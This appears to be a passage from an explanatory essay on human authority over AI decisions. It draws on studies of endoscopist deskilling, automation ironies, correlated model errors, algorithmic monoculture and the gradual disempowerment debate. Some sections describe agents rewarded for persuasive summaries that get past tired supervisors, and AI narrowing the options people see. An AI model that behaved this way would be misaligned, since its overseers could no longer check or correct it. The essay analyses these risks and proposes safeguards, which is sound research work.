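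These positions are closer than they appear in the headlines, because "control" can mean deciding individual cases or setting the rules. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions every minute, but a legislature can still decide where it may drive, who pays for accidents and when to take it off the road. Someone can support that arrangement and also want humans to remain in control of AI. The reported view of some Anthropic employees would be a real disagreement if it extends to the rules. Burnham's call doesn't specify how much a person must decide case by case.

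Amodei's distinction also has a weakness. If separate AI systems decide who gets loans, which patients see a doctor and which reports of child abuse the county investigates, together they may have a large influence on how a society runs, even though each is only completing a task. Democratic control would have to cover all these systems as a group, and there may be nobody responsible for reviewing them that way.

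### Whether authority over the rules is enough

Authority over the rules satisfies the argument about values best, because a department can agree openly on how bad a missed cancer is and apply the same answer to everyone. It can also satisfy accountability, provided the people who set the rules understand the system and accept responsibility for its results. They are often better able to answer for those results than a doctor who didn't choose the software and can't inspect it.

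A woman who wants a hearing on her rejected loan application gains little from knowing that a committee approved the scoring rule last year. She needs a person who can examine her case and change the result, so the rules must give someone some authority over individual cases when people ask for a review. The argument about disasters also requires someone who can act immediately, because a committee that meets once a month can't stop a faulty update on the day it arrives.

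Some people hold that letting a machine control whether a human being lives or dies is wrong in itself, however advanced the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the Holy See as an example. Other critics of autonomous weapons want a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon's 2012 policy doesn't require such real-time control, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Someone who thinks that killing requires a human decision each time won't accept this policy, even if the weapons have a better safety record.

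Authority over rules can also become a formality, just as signing a report can. If an AI drafts 200 pages of rules and a hospital board approves them in an afternoon, the board, much like the doctor with eight seconds per scan, has too little time to check what it is approving. The hospital could test the board's review using Neely's idea of planting known errors. It could add a harmful rule to the draft, see whether the board objected, and remove the rule before anyone used it.

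## What happens over time when people defer to algorithms?

A doctor who would read 80 scans in 100 correctly gains ten correct diagnoses by accepting every answer from software that reads 90 correctly. She should therefore always defer if her skill, the software's error rate and the hospital's knowledge of the software's mistakes stay fixed, but years of deferring may change all three. Each decision to defer can then be right even though the policy of always deferring is wrong, because some of the harm falls on later patients.

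People who defer to algorithms may gradually lose the skill to decide for themselves and come to make similar errors. The data that would reveal the system's errors may also disappear, and people may keep their formal authority but lose their influence. Researchers have measured skill loss and shared errors, though not conclusively. The case for lost data and lost influence rests mostly on models and argument.

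### Loss of skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the centres used it in randomly chosen colonoscopies, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

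| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It was still lower after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists longer-term trends, a different mix of patients and the season as possibilities. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns against blaming AI alone. Because the software was assigned by chance, endoscopists couldn't save it for particular patients, but the patients seen before and after could still differ.

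Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. The endoscopists may instead have searched less carefully once they were used to seeing marks on the screen. A careless habit harms patients too, but it should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

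| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That is only partly reassuring, because endoscopists at a hospital that keeps its software are in the same position as the Polish group.

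The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. These endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline over three years, though learning could have hidden a loss there too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better without it, but they studied only six people. So unaided performance may fall within months of an AI being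 introduced, but it doesn't always.

### The ironies of automation

All these endoscopists still did colonoscopies themselves. The problem is harder when a machine does nearly all the work and a person steps in only if it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, analysed this arrangement in industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore has to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

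Bainbridge explains how each part of the operator's ability suffers:

- **Manual skill:** An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects. An expert who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when the process is behaving strangely.
- **Knowledge of the situation:** Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.
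- **Attention:** Even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.

Her point about later generations may matter most. The people who supervised the first automated plants had learned by running plants manually, but their successors would not have that experience. A hospital whose doctors all trained before the software arrived might see little loss of unaided skill for twenty years, then lose most of it as those doctors retire. The studies of endoscopists were too short to detect this.

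Her argument also applies to deferral. In the earlier example, passing 200 difficult scans to the doctor gained 28 correct diagnoses. If the doctor's accuracy on those scans fell from 80% to the software's 66%, the gain would disappear. Her accuracy might instead rise, since she would see more difficult scans per hour, so a hospital would have to measure it.

### Loss of independence

Even if people keep their skills, they can become less useful as a group when they all consult the same model, because pooling judgements helps only to the extent that people make different errors.

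Switching to another company's model may not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to the older models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts removes about 53% of the squared error when their errors correlate at 0.2, but only about 15% at 0.77.

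The 0.77 figure probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned separately. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) also found useful differences between models. Deliberation made groups that mixed three model families more accurate on tasks from peer review to sports forecasting, but it did not help groups made up of copies of one model.

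Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than one would expect if people were learning more about the answer. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, so people had had little time to start relying on chatbots.

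There is better evidence that AI makes people's creative work more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people who used AI produced less diverse ideas (g = −0.86, interval −1.33 to −0.40), though this result is based on only six comparisons. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than people's ideas in all five datasets.

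How people divide the work with the AI makes a difference. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and then another with ChatGPT 3.5. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with the AI. Some students only approved or rejected what the AI produced, some planned the story and left the writing to the AI, and some worked with it throughout.

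All of these students had the final say. Those who could only approve or reject produced the least varied set of stories, and raters scored their work lower in quality than that of students who worked with the AI throughout. They also saved no time. The experiment used an old model, and they were not allowed to suggest ideas, a stricter limit than in most real work. Still, the results suggest that the power to reject does little to keep people's work distinct if the AI makes all the proposals.

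### One algorithm for everyone

An organisation can gain from adopting a better algorithm while the organisations using it lose as a group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen even if the algorithm never breaks down.

Two hospitals each hire one radiologist from the same three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each has its own hiring panel, and both can use the same algorithm.

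| Where the outstanding applicant is ranked | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a hospital's own panel | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| By the shared algorithm | 60% | 15% | 25% |

A hospital hiring alone should use the algorithm, which picks the best applicant 60% of the time, rather than its own panel, which picks her 50% of the time. If two hospitals both use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, and one of the hospitals gets her 75% of the time. If both use their own panels, the first hires her 50% of the time. When it misses her, the second panel chooses between her and one other applicant, and picks her 65% of the time. One of the hospitals therefore hires her in 50% + 50% × 65% = 82.5% of cases. Two separate panels do better together, even though each is less accurate than the algorithm, because the second is more likely to pick her when the first has missed her.

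Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm won't shut more people out of work, though it may change which people are left without a job.

They also expect organisations to seek independent information when it benefits them. In the example, if the first hospital uses the algorithm, the second gets the outstanding applicant 15% of the time by using it too and 26% of the time by using its own panel, so it has a reason to keep the panel. This incentive does not always protect organisations, because Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed cases in which every organisation sensibly adopts the shared algorithm and they still do worse as a group.

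The protection may weaken further if AI also decides whether to differ. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded them for differing, while people's choices diverged. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the models agreed strongly at first, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions.

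Hedden and Raghavan point out that one algorithm could combine the estimates of many. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combination chose slightly better people than separate algorithms did, and both beat an ordinary shared algorithm. Someone would still have to pay for the separate estimates, which may be why organisations share a simpler system.

### Loss of correction

A doctor who correctly overrules the software also creates a record of its error, and she stops adding to that record if she always defers to it.

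Suppose a hospital judges its software by how often the doctors' final reports agree with it. The software reads 1,000 scans.

| Software's real errors | Errors doctors correct | Accuracy in the records | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 92% | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 150 | 5 | 99.5% | 85% |

The software appears to improve from row to row because doctors are checking it less, even though its real accuracy never rises and finally falls. If its developers use the final reports to train the next version, they will teach it to treat most of the current version's mistakes as correct. Biopsies and later illness will reveal some of the errors, but slowly, and only for some patients.

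When people always follow an algorithm, some of its errors can go unnoticed indefinitely. Suppose a lender's algorithm predicts that 70% of freelancers will repay, but 90% actually would, and the lender requires 80%. While loan officers still make exceptions, they lend to 50 freelancers a year and 45 repay. If the prediction were right, a result that good would occur less than once in a thousand tries, so the lender can see that something is wrong. Once the officers follow the algorithm, no freelancer gets a loan, so the lender gets no new repayment data and may never correct the 70% estimate. If the algorithm were too generous to some group, the lender would soon notice the unpaid loans.

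Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the strongest objection to a shared algorithm. If every lender uses the same one, no competitor will discover that freelancers repay. Some algorithms are designed to favour options on which they have little data. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users will accept them, because each user would have to accept worse results now so that others can decide better later.

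### Supervision that weakens the supervisor

With AI agents, people could both lose skill and stop correcting errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

People who use an AI agent have to follow its plan, read its output and repeatedly approve its actions. After many approvals, they pay less attention to what they are approving. They also do less of the underlying work, so they understand it less well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

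The agent may then learn from the weakened supervision. If the summary reads well, a tired supervisor approves a bad plan that an alert one would reject. If developers count approvals as successes when they train the next version, they will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries. These make the next supervisor's job harder, and the cycle repeats. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and haven't measured it.

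They give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The first is that the task is different, because a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works. The second is that capabilities are improving too fast for people to adjust.

Judging results is different from authorising actions, but the evidence that agents erode people's ability is limited. Much of it comes from studies of chatbots and older automation, and from people's accounts of their own difficulties. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that they became worse at supervising. A convincing test would measure the same supervisors' ability before and after months of working with agents.

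### Loss of influence

People can keep their skills and legal powers and still decide less. For example, a health minister might want to shorten waiting times. An AI considers 40 measures, presents three, summarises the evidence for each and drafts the law. The minister chooses freely and signs, but may not know which 37 measures the AI ruled out. In the trial with randomly assigned preferences, agents steered most of the analysts' choices without removing any options.

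Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control through many small handovers, without any AI trying to seize power:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
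2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more tasks, companies and states that keep people involved fall behind those that don't. Each therefore has a reason to hand over a little more.
3. Once governments and companies need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. An automated police force also can't refuse an unjust order as human officers can.
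4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. Eventually people can no longer direct resources or events, and may be unable to reverse this.

The argument applies even if each handover makes a hospital, company or ministry work better. But the evidence for it consists of historical comparisons, and nobody has measured how far such a process has gone or shown that it would continue to the end.

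*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, gives the most detailed reply. It argues that people would still own the companies and the machines, so they would receive the income even if they earned no wages, and that the leaders of the main states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. It therefore predicts that power will concentrate among a few people unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't reliably pursue what people want. It puts the chance of everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration or of a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

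This reply works better against the claim that everyone loses control than against the worry about lost influence, because most people would lose influence either way. Owning shares can also become a formality if an AI picks the investments, explains the results and advises the owner how to vote. But shareholders today often understand little of what their companies do and still receive the profits.

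The notes add that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But people have to notice the problem first, and the hospital whose records showed 99.5% accuracy would have seen no reason to act. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a defence of the original argument, says that critics discuss the economics and neglect the state and culture. That criticism doesn't apply to these notes, which discuss all three.

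Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the argument leaves out resistance. The feedback loops it describes all make matters worse, but people who feel threatened by a technology organise, strike, vote and pass laws. The dispute among AI companies in November 2026 and the British call for human control are small signs of this. Resistance makes a smooth slide less likely, but it does not necessarily lead to a good outcome, and Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could be among its most serious effects.

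Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), questions whether a peaceful loss of relative power is bad. The aristocracy declined during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost power mostly to other people, who had a claim to it. Whether AI systems could have such a claim is unsettled.

### What refusing to defer would cost

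Societies have often given up skills without much harm. Few people can navigate by the stars or do long division quickly, and most are better off with the tools that replaced these skills. The same could be true in medicine. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, and its software is unavailable for 1% of them. If deferring to the software adds 10 correct diagnoses per 100 scans, the hospital gains 990 a year on the other 9,900. If the doctors' unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the hospital loses 10 correct diagnoses on the remaining 100 scans, so the loss of skill hardly matters.

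Losing a skill matters much more if the hospital relied on that skill to notice when the software was failing. Suppose an update lowers the software's accuracy from 90% to 60%. If doctors notice within a month, the fault causes about 250 more wrong diagnoses. If they don't notice for a year, it causes 3,000, as many as deferring to the working software would prevent in three years. Such a fault is usually harder to notice than a broken calculator because a wrong diagnosis looks like a right one. Giving up a skill is therefore safest where failures are obvious or a separate check exists.

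Refusing to use the software also harms patients. If the doctors decided every case unaided to protect their skills, about 1,000 more patients a year would get a wrong diagnosis. The Alignment Forum notes make the same point about society, that it "could be a grave mistake" not to hand control to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people. But we would have to know that the AI was well aligned before the handover and that it remained so afterward.

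### Keeping the option of taking authority back

A hospital can defer to software in most cases and still keep its ability to stop deferring. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. Having the doctors read one scan in ten without software would cause about 100 extra wrong diagnoses a year. Practising on old scans with known diagnoses would take time but harm nobody. Neither simulators nor old scans can prepare people for a fault that nobody has seen, so Bainbridge also recommended training in general strategies.

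Re-reading sample scans, as suggested earlier, would keep revealing the software's errors. The lender could get the same kind of information by making 50 loans a year to randomly chosen freelancers whom the algorithm rejects. Even if the algorithm were right about them, only about 15 of these loans would fail, which limits the cost of the test.

Hospitals in a region may be able to use models that make different errors without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give different answers about the same person. The hospitals should still check that the models' errors differ, since using different brands doesn't guarantee it.

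Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and assigning approval of the AI's output to someone who doesn't benefit from approving it. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge staff. Research on older systems gives some support to many of these measures, but their effect on people who supervise agents for years is unknown.

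People need specific safeguards to keep their influence over which options are considered. The minister could ask for the full list of 40 measures, with the reasons for dropping each one that was cut, or have a separate team propose options before seeing the AI's. Otherwise, even well-trained, alert people will choose only among options the AI has picked.

An organisation could test whether it can still do without its AI by rehearsing. Once or twice a year, on a quiet day when a delay would harm few patients, the hospital could switch the software off and have its doctors read the scans. If they can't manage the work, the hospital can no longer reject the software in practice, even though it has the right to. It can then start rebuilding that ability before it needs it.
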